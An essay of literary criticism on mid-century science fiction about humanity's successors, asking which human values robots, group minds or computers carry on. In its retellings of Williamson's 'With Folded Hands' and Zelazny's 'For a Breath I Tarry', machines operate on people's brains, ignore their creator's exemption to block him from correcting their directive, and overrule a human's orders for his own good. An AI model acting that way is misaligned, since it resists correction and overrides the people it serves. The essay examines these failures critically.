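# What Survives of Human Values in 1940s–1970s Fiction About Humanity's Successors

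## The stories and the question they share

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, science fiction writers wrote many stories in which humanity gives up its place to something else. The successor might be a population of robots, a weapon that learned to redesign itself, a computer holding everyone's memories, or a single mind formed by a generation of children. In some of these stories people die out first, while in others they survive, healthy and idle, but no longer decide anything. The writers were all asking what happens to the things people cared about once people no longer run the world, though they agreed less on the answer.

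More exactly, the question is which human concerns must still motivate whatever inherits the Earth for the inheritance to be more than a change of owner. Robots that hold the cities and the libraries have inherited something, but they could possess all of it without sharing any of the concerns of the people who left it behind.

A *successor*, or heir, is a being or civilisation that takes over humanity's place and power. It may be something humans built, their own descendants, or a mind they merged to form. *Value continuity* means that what earlier people cared about still guides what the successor does. *Value loss* means that something they cared about no longer guides anyone, even if perfect records of it remain.

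That last condition matters because a successor can inherit power, information or concern without the others. Power is control over the planet, its machines and whoever still lives there. Information is what the successor knows, which can include an accurate account of everything people ever wanted. Concern is what moves it to act. Information is easy to mistake for concern. A historian can describe the duties of a dead religion in detail without feeling bound by any of them, and a successor could know everything about human life in the same way.

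A story of this kind works as a thought experiment. The author sets the conditions and chooses the outcome, and the reader decides whether that outcome is desirable. Fiction can separate two things that usually go together, such as knowing about kindness and being kind. But it can't show how often one would occur without the other, and it is not evidence about real machines.

### Five answers

The gentlest answer is that humanity's successors keep human ideals. In Clifford D. Simak's *City*, robot servants outlast humanity and remain what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* entry calls "the perfect gentlemen's gentlemen".

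Other successors follow their orders without serving the purpose behind them. A *directive* is an order or rule that people build into a machine, as distinct from the purpose they had in mind. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* have the directive "to serve man, to obey, and to guard men from harm", and they will permanently sedate people or operate on their brains if keeping them happy requires it.

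In Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (Science Fiction Quarterly, November 1956), human minds leave their bodies and pass into a vast computer, and their memories survive.

Other heirs give up separate selves. A *group mind* is one mind made of many formerly or partly separate minds, and writers were split about it, judging by The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hive Minds* entry. Most novels about hivelike human societies treat them as repugnant. Yet the idea that the species is destined to become a group mind recurs, and in Theodore Sturgeon and Arthur C. Clarke it seems more like an advance.

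The bleakest possibility is that humanity's heir has goals humans can't understand, or no real goals at all. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety*, self-copying war machines evolve on their own and take over the Earth. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Machines* entry places the story in a decade when writers increasingly showed machines remaking the world without human control, and dates an uneasy reconciliation with them to the 1960s.

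These are the main stories, with the years in which they first appeared.

| Story | Author | Year | Kind of heir | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Last and First Men* | Olaf Stapledon | 1930 | Giant artificial brains grown from human cells | The love of knowledge |
| *The Last Evolution* | John W. Campbell | 1932 | Thinking machines, then beings of pure force | Loyalty to the makers, at least at first |
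| *Twilight* | John W. Campbell | 1934 | Automatic cities, and a curious machine still to come | Services nobody needs; perhaps curiosity |
| *Robots Return* | Robert Moore Williams | 1938 | Robots descended from a spaceship's machines | The wish to know where they came from |
| *Though Dreamers Die* | Lester del Rey | 1944 | Robots who outlive the last people | Their makers' hopes |
| *City* | Clifford D. Simak | 1944–51 | Dogs and robot servants | Service and gentleness; people become a legend |
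| *With Folded Hands* | Jack Williamson | 1947 | Robots that look after people | The order to protect, without the freedom |
| *Second Variety* | Philip K. Dick | 1953 | Weapons that design their own offspring | Killing, and skill at passing for human |
| *Childhood's End* | Arthur C. Clarke | 1953 | Children who merge into a group mind | Nothing their parents can recognise |
| *More Than Human* | Theodore Sturgeon | 1953 | A group mind of gifted outcasts | Distinct people inside it, and a conscience it must learn |
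| *The Last Question* | Isaac Asimov | 1956 | A computer that takes in human minds | Memories, and one unanswered question |
| *For a Breath I Tarry* | Roger Zelazny | 1966 | Machines tending an empty Earth | Old orders, and one machine's wish to understand people |
| *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* | Isaac Asimov | 1974 | Robots that must obey "human beings" | The rule, with a new answer to who is human |

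### Four questions to put to each story

The last column of the table flattens a good deal. Two heirs can both "keep" kindness when one of them acts on it and the other has it on file. Four questions bring out the difference:

1. What does the successor carry over from the people before it?
2. Does what it carries over still move it to act, or does it merely know about it?
3. Who judges the result? In many of these stories the only witness left is the heir, or a last human with very little time and no alternative.
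4. Did anyone approve, and when? *Prior endorsement* is approval of a change, with full knowledge of it, by those who have not yet undergone it. *Later endorsement* is approval by the being that the change has already altered. Later endorsement is much easier to get, since the change may have altered the judge's standards along with everything else.

### Four cases from before 1940

*Last and First Men* (Stapledon, 1930) is the oldest story in the table and the most carefully worked out. It follows a series of human species over some two billion years. The third species, the Third Men, set out to breed a super-brain. One attempt, twelve feet across, goes mad and dies after four years. Centuries later the breeders fill a forty-foot concrete turret with living brain tissue and give it an electric pump for a heart and a chemical factory for a gut. This brain survives and in time rules them.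 After three thousand years it makes some ten thousand more of its kind, called the Fourth Men, or Great Brains.

It would be easy to sum them up as minds that cannot value anything, but they value knowledge so much that some of them give up their sanity for it. Stapledon leaves the first brain with no normal instincts "save curiosity and constructiveness". Its information about people is superb. It reconstructs the history of every earlier human people, and it works out a psychology good enough to govern an emotional race whose emotions it hardly shares. So the Great Brains end up with all the power, nearly all the information, and one human concern out of many. (A much later argument holds that losing even one part of human values could make the future nearly worthless; here one part is almost all that is left.)

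When the Great Brains order the slaughter of all useless animals, the Third Men revolt, and the Brains kill all of them except a docile breed under telepathic control and some caged specimens. The Brains torture the specimens for thousands of years, hoping to learn how to build a better brain. They discover instead that the captives value love, art, the life of the body and one another with the same clear conviction that the Brains feel about knowledge. Stapledon has the Brains conclude that their real defect is "the limitation of their insight into values", and that they cannot repair it because it comes from having too little body and lower brain.

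The Brains then make the strange decision to breed better-balanced replacements for themselves, on the grounds that such minds will *know* more. Discovering what people valued has not made the Brains value it too. They treat it as a research finding and act on it out of curiosity, which was always their one concern. The old human aims return and flourish among the Fifth Men, the species that follows, even though the Brains never shared most of them. Stapledon adds that these aims gradually take second place to new ones, as far beyond present-day people as ours are beyond apes.

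The Third Men were divided over whether to endorse the project, and the split set off centuries of religious war. Its supporters approved of a super-brain before anybody knew what one would be like, so their endorsement was far from fully informed. By the time of the revolt, their descendants were muttering that the experiment had been a disaster.

Campbell (1932) was far more cheerful about humanity being replaced in *The Last Evolution*. In the year 2538, two million people live on good terms with machines more intelligent than they are. Invaders from another star sweep the Earth with rays that kill every living thing but leave the machines untouched. The machines fight for their makers but manage to shield only two men, Roal and Trest. Roal calls the machines "the children of men" and decides, with everyone else dead, that "Man is gone, and it is better". F-2, the machine narrator, promises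 to go on "completing the dreams you dreamt".

After making this promise, F-2 builds a being of pure force, which announces that it can exist alone and attacks its maker. F-2 destroys it and tries again. The second being calls itself an heir of man, and it drives the invaders off without killing them because, it says, killing them is unnecessary. Campbell never explains why two beings from the same builder and apparatus turn out so differently. This is awkward for a story so confident about progress, because it makes the survival of anything human look like luck. About 125,000 years later, millions of beings of force fill the solar system, and F-2 calls them eternal and omniscient without mentioning whether they are still completing humanity's dreams.

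Roal comes closest to endorsing a successor in advance, since he praises a machine of living force before one exists. But he is guessing what it will be, and he has no other future to choose. After him the machines do the judging, and F-2 dismisses both humanity and machines like itself as poor and inefficient.

*Twilight* (Campbell, 1934), published two years later, has a very different mood. A scientist named Ares Sen Kenlin travels seven million years ahead from the year 3059 and finds cities that people left perhaps 300,000 years earlier. The machines still tend the gardens, light the rooms and serve fresh food because nobody ordered them to stop. In one hall, a song of human triumph starts when he walks in. The values are lost even though the recordings still work, because the language has changed so much that the surviving people can't understand their ancestors' voices.

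Those people are gentle, long-lived and very clever, but they have lost, or very nearly lost, their curiosity. One of them does quintuple integrals in his head, but only when Kenlin asks him to. Before going home, Kenlin wakes five thinking machines that somebody switched off ages ago, links them together, and orders them to build "a curious machine." The story ends without showing whether they succeed, so it presents only a plan for preserving this human value.

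It is also one man's plan. No one in that future asked for a curious successor, and Kenlin, who says he loves science, picks the trait a scientist would miss most. The people around him are still kind, but he doesn't think to order a kind machine. Stapledon's *Last and First Men* makes this look like a serious oversight. Its first Great Brain is "a huge bump of curiosity" with hands, and the Third Men suffer under its rule.

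In *Robots Return* (1938), Robert Moore Williams imagined heirs who have power but don't know their origins. Three robots from a distant planet come to Earth to learn them. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, they discover to their surprise that humans designed their ancestors and took them along when fleeing a dying Earth. The humans died on the way, and the robots settled another world and evolved there. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts the story among the sentimental ones, in which the robots "accept the disappointment nobly". Their journey suggests curiosity, though a robot species might have developed that on its own. Learning who made them need not change how they act, so the discovery alone does not amount to value continuity.

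Readers could soon read stories like these as chapters of one history. In 1953 the editor Martin Greenberg arranged ten of them in the anthology *The Robot and the Man* to run from the first thinking machine to a far future in which robots have outlived their makers. Greenberg altered the texts to make them fit, and the reviewer Mark Reinsberg objected that this "deprives the collection of variety". The objection seems right, since much of the stories' interest lies in their disagreements. In Joseph E. Kelleam's *Rust*, which comes just before *Robots Return* in the book, the last robots on Earth try to build more of their kind but corrode before they manage it.

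## Heirs that keep human ideals

An *ideal*, unlike an order given to a machine, is a standard that an heir can apply to cases nobody foresaw and use to judge the people it came from. A servant ordered to lay the table for eight will do only that, but one who cares about hospitality will set a ninth place when a stranger knocks, and will think less of a master who sends the stranger away. On most evenings the two servants do the same work, so a neighbour looking in couldn't tell them apart.

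An heir has kept a human ideal only if it can apply that ideal to new situations and judge when its makers fell short of it. The second ability is hard to show in these stories because the makers are usually dead. Lester del Rey and Clifford D. Simak both solved this by including a living human in the crucial scene, even when the heirs had to grow or wake one.

### The last man's order

In del Rey's *Though Dreamers Die* (*Astounding*, February 1944), Jorgen wakes aboard a starship after ninety years of suspended animation. A plague has emptied Earth and reached Mars ahead of the refugees, so five small robots have flown the last few humans on toward the stars. The robots have found a planet much like Earth, but the plague has killed the other sleepers. Dr. Craig, who organised the escape, spent twenty years awake trying serums before he died of old age and a stroke. The robots' last attempt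 to save a woman named Anna Holt failed two days before Jorgen woke. Jorgen is also infected, though he may live another thirty years.

In the final entry of the notebook he left, Craig wrote that "the dreamers and their progeny may die, but the dream cannot." Jorgen reads this and doesn't believe it. He is the last dreamer, so he expects the dream to end in about thirty years.

Jorgen changes his mind after hearing a robot describe an imaginary city. The ship lands beside a natural harbour, and one of the robots, Five, begins unasked to describe the city that could have stood there, with a white bridge, houses among the hills, factories beyond the river's bend, and a park on an island. Five adds a winged statue with its arms raised, then corrects himself and says that one arm is up and the other is held down toward the city. The correction is a clever touch, because it shows that Five is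 making the city up as he talks rather than reciting a stored plan. When Jorgen can only curse, Five replies, "I do not regret the dream I had."

These robots also take orders, but del Rey clearly separates the orders from the dream. When a human says "I demand obedience," a built-in compulsion makes the robots comply, and Five does so reluctantly. But the city came from him unprompted, on a planet no human had ever planned for, so he easily passes the first test.

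Jorgen argues for leaving everything to the robots because they can carry on human hopes. Their inventor, Thoradson, believed that success depended on giving them a working sense of the word "I", and Craig's last recorded words, which had sounded like raving, point back to that belief. Jorgen reasons that a being with an "I" can have hopes of its own, and that Five plainly shares the old human hope for a better and more beautiful world. In his view, that hope can therefore continue without humans, and the robots are humanity's offspring in spirit, if not in body.

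The claim that Five has a hope of his own is the weak step in the argument, and Five himself objects to it. He says he can build the city, but asks who will live there, because the streets he imagined were full of people. Another robot, Two, adds that without people "the dreams we had would be barren to us." This suggests that the robots' ideal was always a beautiful city for people to live in, and people are about to die out.

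Jorgen attributes the robots' objection to conditioning. He has heard that slaves sometimes wept when they were freed, though their children learned to live for themselves. He decides to remove the robots' memory of humanity because he thinks it will keep them servants for good. They will forget Earth, mankind, their own history and where they came from, but keep their technical knowledge, hopes, courage and wish to shape a world. Five sees what is coming and cries "No, master!" Jorgen uses the formula anyway, tells all five to lie down on the beach as if asleep, and flies off with the dead so that his presence won't spoil the plan.

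It is a generous act, but a peculiar way to free anyone. The robots understood the change they would undergo and refused it. They can't approve of it later either, because when they wake up they won't know there was anything to approve. The command also does less than Jorgen seems to think. It erases the robots' memories but leaves their compulsion to obey, so a human who knew the right words could presumably start giving them orders again. His plan avoids this risk only because he is the last human.

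The robots do lose their devotion to people, which was among their strongest motives and surely one of the better things their makers gave them. Jorgen removes it deliberately. When he then tries to picture the finished city, he can't imagine robots in its streets. He sees people there instead, and tells himself that this is only habit. He grants that the real city may have no laughter, but reasons that it will also have no tears, poverty or misery, a trade many people would refuse.

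Before lying down, Five takes a star map showing a sun with nine planets and heavily circles the third. When he wakes, he will have no idea why he is holding it. He has obeyed every word of the order but still left a way back to Earth. This is as close as anyone in the story comes to the second test, a robot who thinks his maker is mistaken. Jorgen notices the map and closes Five's metal fingers more firmly around it. The ending fits with the opening of *Robots Return*, published six years earlier, in which robots come to Earth without knowing who made them.

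### An instinct nobody could find

Eight years later del Rey imagined robots who really had forgotten. *Instinct* (January 1952, reprinted in *The Best of Lester del Rey*, 1978) is set about a million years into the robots' history. War ruined the factories, and a biological weapon probably finished off the human race. Only two robots lasted long enough to build a third, who had to restart the robot race almost from nothing. Their descendants now colonise other stars. They know humanity from scraps and legends, and although they have recreated the pig, they cannot work out what pigs were for.

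A robot biochemist named Senthree has spent four hundred years trying to recreate a human being, for a practical reason. Robots can think of a thousand improvements to themselves, such as extra arms, antigravity or new brain circuits, but they are afraid to make them. One school of thought holds that nobody can build a race better than itself, so humans must have been superior and must have had reasons for designing robots as they did. The robots also worry because humans were planning to change themselves shortly before disappearing.

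Senthree suspects that humans died out because they had an instinct to fight and couldn't get rid of it once they no longer needed it. He defines instinct as a response that nobody has to learn, like recoiling from a rattlesnake's rattle on first hearing it. If he is right, robots can safely redesign themselves, because they have no instincts; fifty years of research has found none. To find out, he needs a living creature with both instinct and intelligence, so that he can see which wins.

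Senthree's first eleven couples die. Then the Director announces that the money will go to new planets instead, and Senthree has until the next day. An ancient robot surgeon, dug out of a tar pit on Venus, shows him which genes he got wrong. His colleague Beswun nests four time fields inside one another, each speeding up time about ninefold. Together they speed it up about 6,600 times, and with a little extra push, twenty years of growth fit into a day. A man and a woman grow up overnight. The man's first recorded remark is "Hey, you robots, when do we eat around here?"

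Senthree hurries over, wondering how to greet him. When he enters the room he stops wondering. He bows, and hears himself say softly, "Nothing, Master. Only to serve you."

The ending of *Instinct* is a good joke, but it also undermines Jorgen's plan in *Though Dreamers Die*. Jorgen assumed that robots who forgot their makers would stop being servants. The robots in *Instinct* have forgotten nearly everything about humans, governed themselves for ages and reached the stars, yet one rude, hungry man makes them servants again. Their fifty years of research couldn't have found the instinct to serve because there was no human to trigger it. Del Rey chose different conditions for the two stories, so the second can't refute the first. But nobody changes the robots' wiring in either story, so Jorgen's robots might have kept the same instinct.

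The robots here inherit an order, though obeying it may feel like devotion. Senthree describes real instinct as so deep that no reason can overcome it, so the robots can't use it to judge anyone. Before he has met the man, he is already making excuses for him, reflecting that some humans in the old books were polite and others crude. A robot with an ideal of service might have fed the couple and then asked whether two newcomers should be in charge.

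The robots also have other concerns. Senthree loves his work and wants his people to become everything they might be. These concerns look much more like ideals, and he may well have developed them without human help. The story ends at the bow, so it doesn't show whether they last.

### The Dogs, the ants and the poison

Simak's *City* is gentler, and its heirs are dogs rather than machines. In one of the early stories, Bruce Webster is raising dogs toward human intelligence. He wants a different kind of mind that will work alongside the human mind and arrive at philosophies humans couldn't. Most people later leave Earth for a new kind of life on Jupiter. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simak, Clifford D* entry, the Webster family's robot, Jenkins, stays behind to oversee the "forced Evolution" of the Dogs. The Dogs use robots as their hands and in turn begin raising the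 other animals, in a world where nobody kills.

The remaining humans stay away from the Dogs, partly by design. According to Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, about five thousand people remain in the domed city of Geneva in *Hobbies*, and most have grown bored and gone to sleep in tanks. Jon Webster visits the old family house, sees the peaceful civilisation growing up there and decides that humans must not interfere with it. He seals Geneva with himself and everyone else in the city inside. A few humans still live free elsewhere, and Jenkins eventually takes their descendants to another dimension. A Prince Books blurb calls the leftover humans perhaps the most dangerous threat the Dogs face.

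By the time of *The Simple Way*, first published in 1951 as *The Trouble with Ants*, two guardians have gone to great lengths to keep a human habit out of the Dogs' world. In the story, that work comes under pressure.

1. Long ago a mutant named Joe raised a colony of ants under a dome, and then smashed the dome and kicked the colony apart. The freed ants have since put up a building that covers a whole township and keeps growing.
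2. They plant flea-sized devices on animals, and these draw the animals' robots away to work on the building. The Dogs are losing their hands along with their land.
3. Jenkins comes back to help. The Dogs could move to the "cobbly worlds", which lie in other dimensions, but that means abandoning Earth to the ants.
4. Looking for another way, Jenkins goes to Geneva and wakes Jon Webster. Webster recommends poison.
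5. The Dogs have no chemistry, and nobody has practised killing for five thousand years. To use the poison, Jenkins would have to bring back the skill and also the idea that killing is a reasonable way to deal with a nuisance.
6. So he can save the Dogs' world by teaching it to kill, or keep it from killing and lose it.

Jenkins decides not to use poison. According to EBSCO's summary of the book, the animals leave for other dimensions, the wild robots go to the stars, and the ants keep building.

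It matters that the advice comes from Jon Webster, who sealed himself away to protect the Dogs from human ways. When somebody wakes him to ask for help, he suggests poison, a typically human solution. He probably doesn't see any contradiction, because most people think of poisoning ants as a household chore and hardly count it as killing. The Dogs' rule against killing has no such exception, and these ants run something like an industry. Humans preached against killing for thousands of years while allowing wars, executions and pest control. The Dogs followed that teaching literally and lost the Earth as a result.

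This is the clearest case here of an ideal. It applies to a situation that neither the Websters nor Jenkins could have foreseen, and Jenkins uses it to judge a Webster's advice and reject it. The Encyclopedia's entry describes Jenkins as uncomfortably servile in the earlier stories and compares him to Stepin Fetchit, a 1930s film actor whose name came to stand for a demeaning stereotype of Black servants. That servility makes his refusal more striking. His attitude is now far from "Only to serve you," although he isn't disobeying anyone, since Webster gives him advice and not a command.

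It's less clear that the Dogs hold the ideal themselves. They don't kill, but they don't know how to, and nobody has given them a serious reason to want to. They aren't showing restraint by doing without poison, because they have never had the option of using it. Jenkins, by contrast, knows both ways of living and chooses one.

Simak also softened the price. The animals have somewhere else to go, so keeping their rule costs them a home and not their lives. With the cobbly worlds out of reach, Jenkins would have been choosing between poison and the slow ruin of everyone he had brought up. It would be harder to admire him for refusing then, and perhaps harder for Simak to have him refuse. John W. Campbell, who had run the seven earlier stories as editor of *Astounding*, disliked the idea of ants inheriting the Earth, and Simak had to sell this one to another magazine. (Campbell the author had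 been quite happy to hand the solar system to beings of pure force.)

The Dogs are heirs to humanity's values, since they still live by a human ideal, but they have lost humanity's place on Earth to the ants. In *Epilog*, a story Simak added in 1973, Jenkins is still puzzling over the ants many thousands of years later.

### Who chooses what to pass on

Jorgen and Jenkins both practise *selective inheritance*: someone chooses which human values an heir will receive and leaves out the rest. The obvious objection is that the omitted values are still lost. If people cared about ten things and the heir cares about two, the other eight no longer guide anyone, however admirable the two may be. The values are also harder to separate than the choosers hope. In humans, the violence that Jenkins keeps away from the Dogs was connected to a readiness to fight for a home and the people in it, which most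 societies have considered a virtue. Because the Dogs lack that readiness, they can only leave.

One can object that humans have always tried to pass on only the better part of themselves. Parents don't want their children to inherit a grudge, and nobody thinks a family has lost a value when the grandchildren drop a feud. Most killers, too, have killed to get or protect something, and few have prized killing for its own sake, so an heir that gives it up has lost only a means to other ends. People who spent their lives preaching peace might feel that the Dogs had finally listened to them.

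That reply suits *City* better than *Though Dreamers Die*, since devotion to other people is not like a family feud. Parents are also not the only influence on their children. Children meet other adults, read books their parents dislike and often inherit the family temper anyway, so they can still acquire what their parents leave out. But Jorgen edits the five minds that will found an entire people, and nobody remains who could supply what he cut.

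It therefore matters a great deal who chooses. Jorgen, who designed the starship, saves a future with rockets, helicopters and a fine harbour. He settles on it within a day or so of learning that he is the last man alive. Kenlin, the scientist in Campbell's *Twilight*, similarly asked for a machine that would be curious. In *Instinct* nobody knows who gave the robots their urge to serve, but it was presumably convenient for humans.

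Bruce Webster and Jenkins both shaped the Dogs, but with different aims. Webster wanted minds unlike ours, and by his standard an heir who won't poison ants is a success. Jenkins wanted a world without killing, and he decided for everyone in it. A participant in *City Question 7*, an online readers' discussion, complained, fairly, that Jenkins makes "pretty much all of the crucial decisions" in the book. He has better judgement than Jorgen and far more experience, but he gives the Dogs no more say over the poison than Jorgen gave the five robots over their memories.

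Neither chooser has a neutral standard. He has to judge which part of humanity is better by using something humanity taught him, and another person would start from a different part of that teaching. A chooser can at least leave the heirs some way to check his work, but Five has to devise his own with a pencil and a map. In the 1952 book, Simak presents the stories of *City* as legends that the Dogs tell one another. *The Simple Way* is one of these legends, so the Dogs eventually hear about the poison, long after they could have done anything about the ants.

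## Heirs that keep human orders after their purpose has gone

In *City*, Jenkins could turn down the poison because he knew what the Dogs' rule against killing was for. Most machines in these stories don't know the purpose of the orders people gave them, and they keep carrying them out long after the orders have stopped doing anyone any good.

An order has parts that are easy to confuse. Suppose a farmer paints "Keep this gate shut" on a board. The *directive* is the instruction itself. Its *purpose* is what the farmer hoped it would do, which is keep the sheep off the road. The *referent* of "this gate" is whatever the words pick out, here the gate the board hangs on.

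Walkers can follow a farmer's sign to shut the gate exactly and still fail the farmer. A very conscientious walker might weld the gate shut, which also keeps the sheep from their other field. People might go on latching the gate for thirty years after the farmer has sold the flock. Or the sign might blow down and someone might hang it on the next gate, so that everyone shuts that one while the sheep wander out through the first. Jack Williamson, Roger Zelazny and Isaac Asimov each wrote a story about one of these failures on a larger scale.

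### Guarded from everything

Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Sam Moskowitz reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*, follows Underhill, a small-town dealer in clumsy household androids. He finds that a rival, the Humanoid Institute, has opened on a vacant lot. It employs no people. Its sleek black robots, the humanoids, are the limbs and senses of a single brain, the Central, on a planet 109 light-years away. They offer every household a free trial, then ask for the customer's property in exchange for permanent service.

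Soon they are running the bank and assisting all the judges. One of them does Underhill's wife's hair, gives his daughter her music lesson and begins rebuilding the house, with sliding doors that he can't open. When he asks for doorknobs so he can get into the bathroom by himself, it tells him that people don't need to open doors.

The humanoids' Prime Directive is to serve, obey and guard men from harm. Its wording doesn't rank these three duties, but in practice guarding comes first. When Underhill says he will run his own business and take care of himself, a humanoid answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. When *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947) first ran the story, the editors blamed the third duty in a line under the title: "to protect—was to destroy!"

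The humanoids do so much damage because they have no idea when protection is enough. A guard who stops when told to does little damage, so the aim of protecting people seems only partly to blame. Almost anything worth doing carries some risk, so a machine that must prevent all harm will eventually object to nearly everything. The humanoids have banned most active sports as too dangerous, and science because people can make dangerous things in laboratories. They ration alcohol. They evidently count unhappiness as a harm too, and have hidden everything a person might use for suicide.

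Underhill learns most of this from his wife's new lodger, a ragged old man named Sledge, who invented the humanoids. One of his discoveries had led to a war that killed most of the life on his planet. He stopped trusting people and set out to build machines "able to save men from themselves". He wanted to end war, crime, poverty and human blundering. He also built the Central so that nobody could tamper with it.

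Then a man broke into Sledge's office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids explained to Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the Prime Directive, and took the gunman away to an operating room. When Sledge saw him again, he had "a pale silly grin" and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids because they existed to make men happy. He seems to have meant it. Patients treated this way would all say they were satisfied, but their later endorsement is worthless because the machines they endorse produced it.

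Sledge toured the planet and found people sitting about with nothing left to do. He decided to change the directive so that people could work, play and risk their lives if they pleased. He thought he could do this because he had exempted himself, ordering that no humanoid touch him or interfere with him unless he asked. But when he reached for the crucial relays, the humanoids ignored the exemption, put him on a ship, and told him he had become as dangerous as any man. He went back three times with weapons, and their patrols stopped him each time.

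The humanoids are arguably doing more or less what Sledge wanted when he wrote their directive. By his own account, he hated human frailty, worshipped efficiency, and meant to take dangerous choices out of people's hands. On this reading, the directive carried out his purpose quite well, and he changed his mind later. The more obvious reading is that his purpose was good but he worded it badly.

The story supports the objection up to a point. But Sledge also expected people to be grateful, and was astonished when one wasn't. He seems to have assumed that once people were safe, they would get on with whatever they wanted to be safe for. It never occurred to him to write that purpose down, because he had never seen protection so thorough that it left people without one.

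The wording was only half of Sledge's mistake. The other half was locking the relays so securely that he could not correct his own error. If he could still have reached them, he would have had a few bad years and then fixed it. He locked them because any access he kept for himself could also have let somebody worse corrupt Central. Politicians and soldiers had already tried to get unrestricted machines out of him for their own wars, and he had just seen what people do with weapons.

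Williamson didn't think the outcome was inevitable. The ending of the novel that followed, *The Humanoids*, "decisively overturned the moral" of the earlier story, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automation* entry. The novel has the same machines and the same directive, which is a good reason to read *With Folded Hands* as showing only one way a protective order can go wrong.

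### A plan nobody may question

The humanoids still have people to look after, but the machines in Zelazny's *For a Breath I Tarry* (1966) follow an order that has outlived everyone it was meant to help. Before humanity died out, people put a machine called Solcom into orbit and gave it the power to rebuild the world. They buried a second machine, Divcom, underground to take over if war damaged the first. A stray missile damaged Solcom, which then repaired itself. Divcom maintains that any damage puts it in charge, while Solcom takes the directive to mean damage beyond repair.

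No humans are left to ask, so for ages the machines Solcom and Divcom have both been rebuilding the Earth, each tearing down what the other builds. Divcom blows up four of Solcom's bridges, and its agent explains that one of them should have stood a quarter of a mile further down the river.

The hero is Frost, a forty-foot cube at the North Pole who manages half the planet for Solcom. The work takes him a few hours a day, and in the rest of his time he studies Man as a hobby. Solcom won't tell him much about people, but Divcom offers him everything that survives of human culture, through a small wandering machine named Mordel. In return, Frost must serve Divcom for good if he ever concludes that he cannot become a man.

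Frost reads between a hundred and a hundred and fifty books a week for more than a century, which comes to well over half a million. He goes through the films, the music, the hairbrushes and the tops of Mason jars. He builds himself eyes and watches the sun go down in California, and reports that it was "like a sunrise, in reverse". He copies a statue, carves a plain cube as a self-portrait, and paints a lake with the colours shuffled at random. None of it gives him any feeling whatever. (Divcom spends nearly a century studying the painting before it decides that it isn't art.)

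Mordel had warned Frost, using a piece of ice as an example. Frost could tell its weight, dimensions and temperature at a glance, which no man could do, but a man would know that it was cold. Frost answers that he need only learn the temperature below which people call a thing cold. Mordel replies that Frost would then "possess another measurement". When Frost finishes the library, his information about human beings is as complete as it will ever be, but he is no closer to sharing the experiences it describes.

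Frost decides that he needs a body. He digs seventeen frozen corpses out of the polar ice, finds living cells in them, and grows new human bodies in a laboratory in South Carolina. When he is ready to transfer his mind into one, Solcom forbids it as contrary to the plan. Frost asks what the plan is for, and Solcom tells him that it is for rebuilding and maintaining the Earth, as Man ordered. When Frost asks why Man ordered it, Solcom replies that nobody may question the orders of Man. Frost answers his own question by saying that people wanted somewhere to live, and asks, "What good is a house with no one to live in it?"

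Solcom goes on building bridges even though it has all the information it needs to see that their purpose has lapsed. It knows that people aren't coming back, having punished the machine that killed the last of them. Its earlier work is easier to defend. A caretaker shouldn't stop work as soon as he thinks the owners have gone, and it made sense to keep the roads mended while some people survived in a hidden city in the Andes, since they or their children might have come out.

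Brian Aldiss took the opposite case, in which the machines lose their orders and have no plan to fall back on. Danielson, in *Reading, Short And Deep #047*, traces Aldiss's *But Who Can Replace a Man?* to the June 1958 issue of *Infinity Science Fiction*. In the story, some farm machines stand about in the sun asking one another what will happen now. The radio operator has told them that people suffered a "diet deficiency". None of them knows what that is, but they believe him because he has a class-two brain. In the city, machines are already fighting. Solcom can work unsupervised for thousands of years, whereas Aldiss's field-minder needs somebody to give it the next job and looks to the nearest machine of higher rank. One advantage of its ignorance is that it knows something has gone wrong.

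### The bones in the Ore-Crusher

In Zelazny's story, Solcom built the Ore-Crusher to supply metal for the rebuilding. While digging near the last man's burrow, the machine scooped him up with a load of ore and stopped its hammer too late to save him. Solcom condemned it to carry his bones forever and tell the story to every machine it met, and it still wanders the Earth. Because it carries the bones, its words have the force of a man's words, so when it says "Hear my story", builders stop building and stand there until it has finished.

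Any trace of a human being is enough to make the machines obey, much as one hungry man was enough for the robots in del Rey's *Instinct*. They obey even though the bones can't want anything and listening to the story does nobody any good. The Ore-Crusher never disobeyed anyone either. It crushed the last human while working on a plan to make the Earth fit for people.

Frost meets the Ore-Crusher early in his travels, while he is trying out his new senses, and is as helpless as everyone else. Afterwards he tears out his eyes and ears. "I am not yet a Man," he says, because the Ore-Crusher would have known him if he were. Its recognition is a better test than the sunset because it doesn't depend on Frost's opinion of himself.

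Frost's first trial in a human body lasts five minutes. He screams, falls off the table, curls up and cries. Mordel, as a good machine should, asks him for his orders, and he manages to say "I – fear!" Frost then returns to his own circuits and reports that he has failed. The light, noise and smell were jumbled, and he could measure none of it. Divcom claims him at once under the bargain.

The other machines aren't so sure. Solcom remarks that only a man can know fear. Frost says that nothing matters, including the rebuilding, the Earth and himself. Beta, the machine that runs the southern hemisphere, asks whether anything but a man can know despair. While they argue, the Ore-Crusher arrives and begins its story. Frost tells it to go away and crush ore. It stops, sets the bones down and leaves, and Solcom orders a coffin for them, built to regulation specifications.

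The machines reason from what Mordel said about the ice. A machine knows only what it can measure, and it can't measure fear or despair, so anyone who has felt them can't be a machine. Despair is especially good evidence because a machine like Solcom can't even consider whether the plan is worth carrying out, and Frost has just concluded that it isn't. Under the bargain, Frost's own belief that he had failed was supposed to settle the matter, but the way he announces it convinces everyone that he has succeeded.

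This proof has gaps. The machines have never tested the premise that only a man can know fear. Frost has also read every surviving book, so he could easily use the right words without the feelings; he once told Beta that he was "sorry" and explained that this was a figure of speech. But he has a strong reason not to pretend, because admitting failure puts him under Divcom's control for as long as he functions. The Ore-Crusher also obeys him, although Zelazny never explains what it detects.

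Frost begs the machines not to put him back in the body. It is the first order any living man has given in ages, and they overrule it for his own good, as the humanoids overrule Underhill. Divcom points out that if Frost is a man, they can't disobey him, but they must also protect his life and keep it in his body. They put protection first. Frost asks whether they have no pity. "No," says Mordel, "I only know measurement," and then he adds duty.

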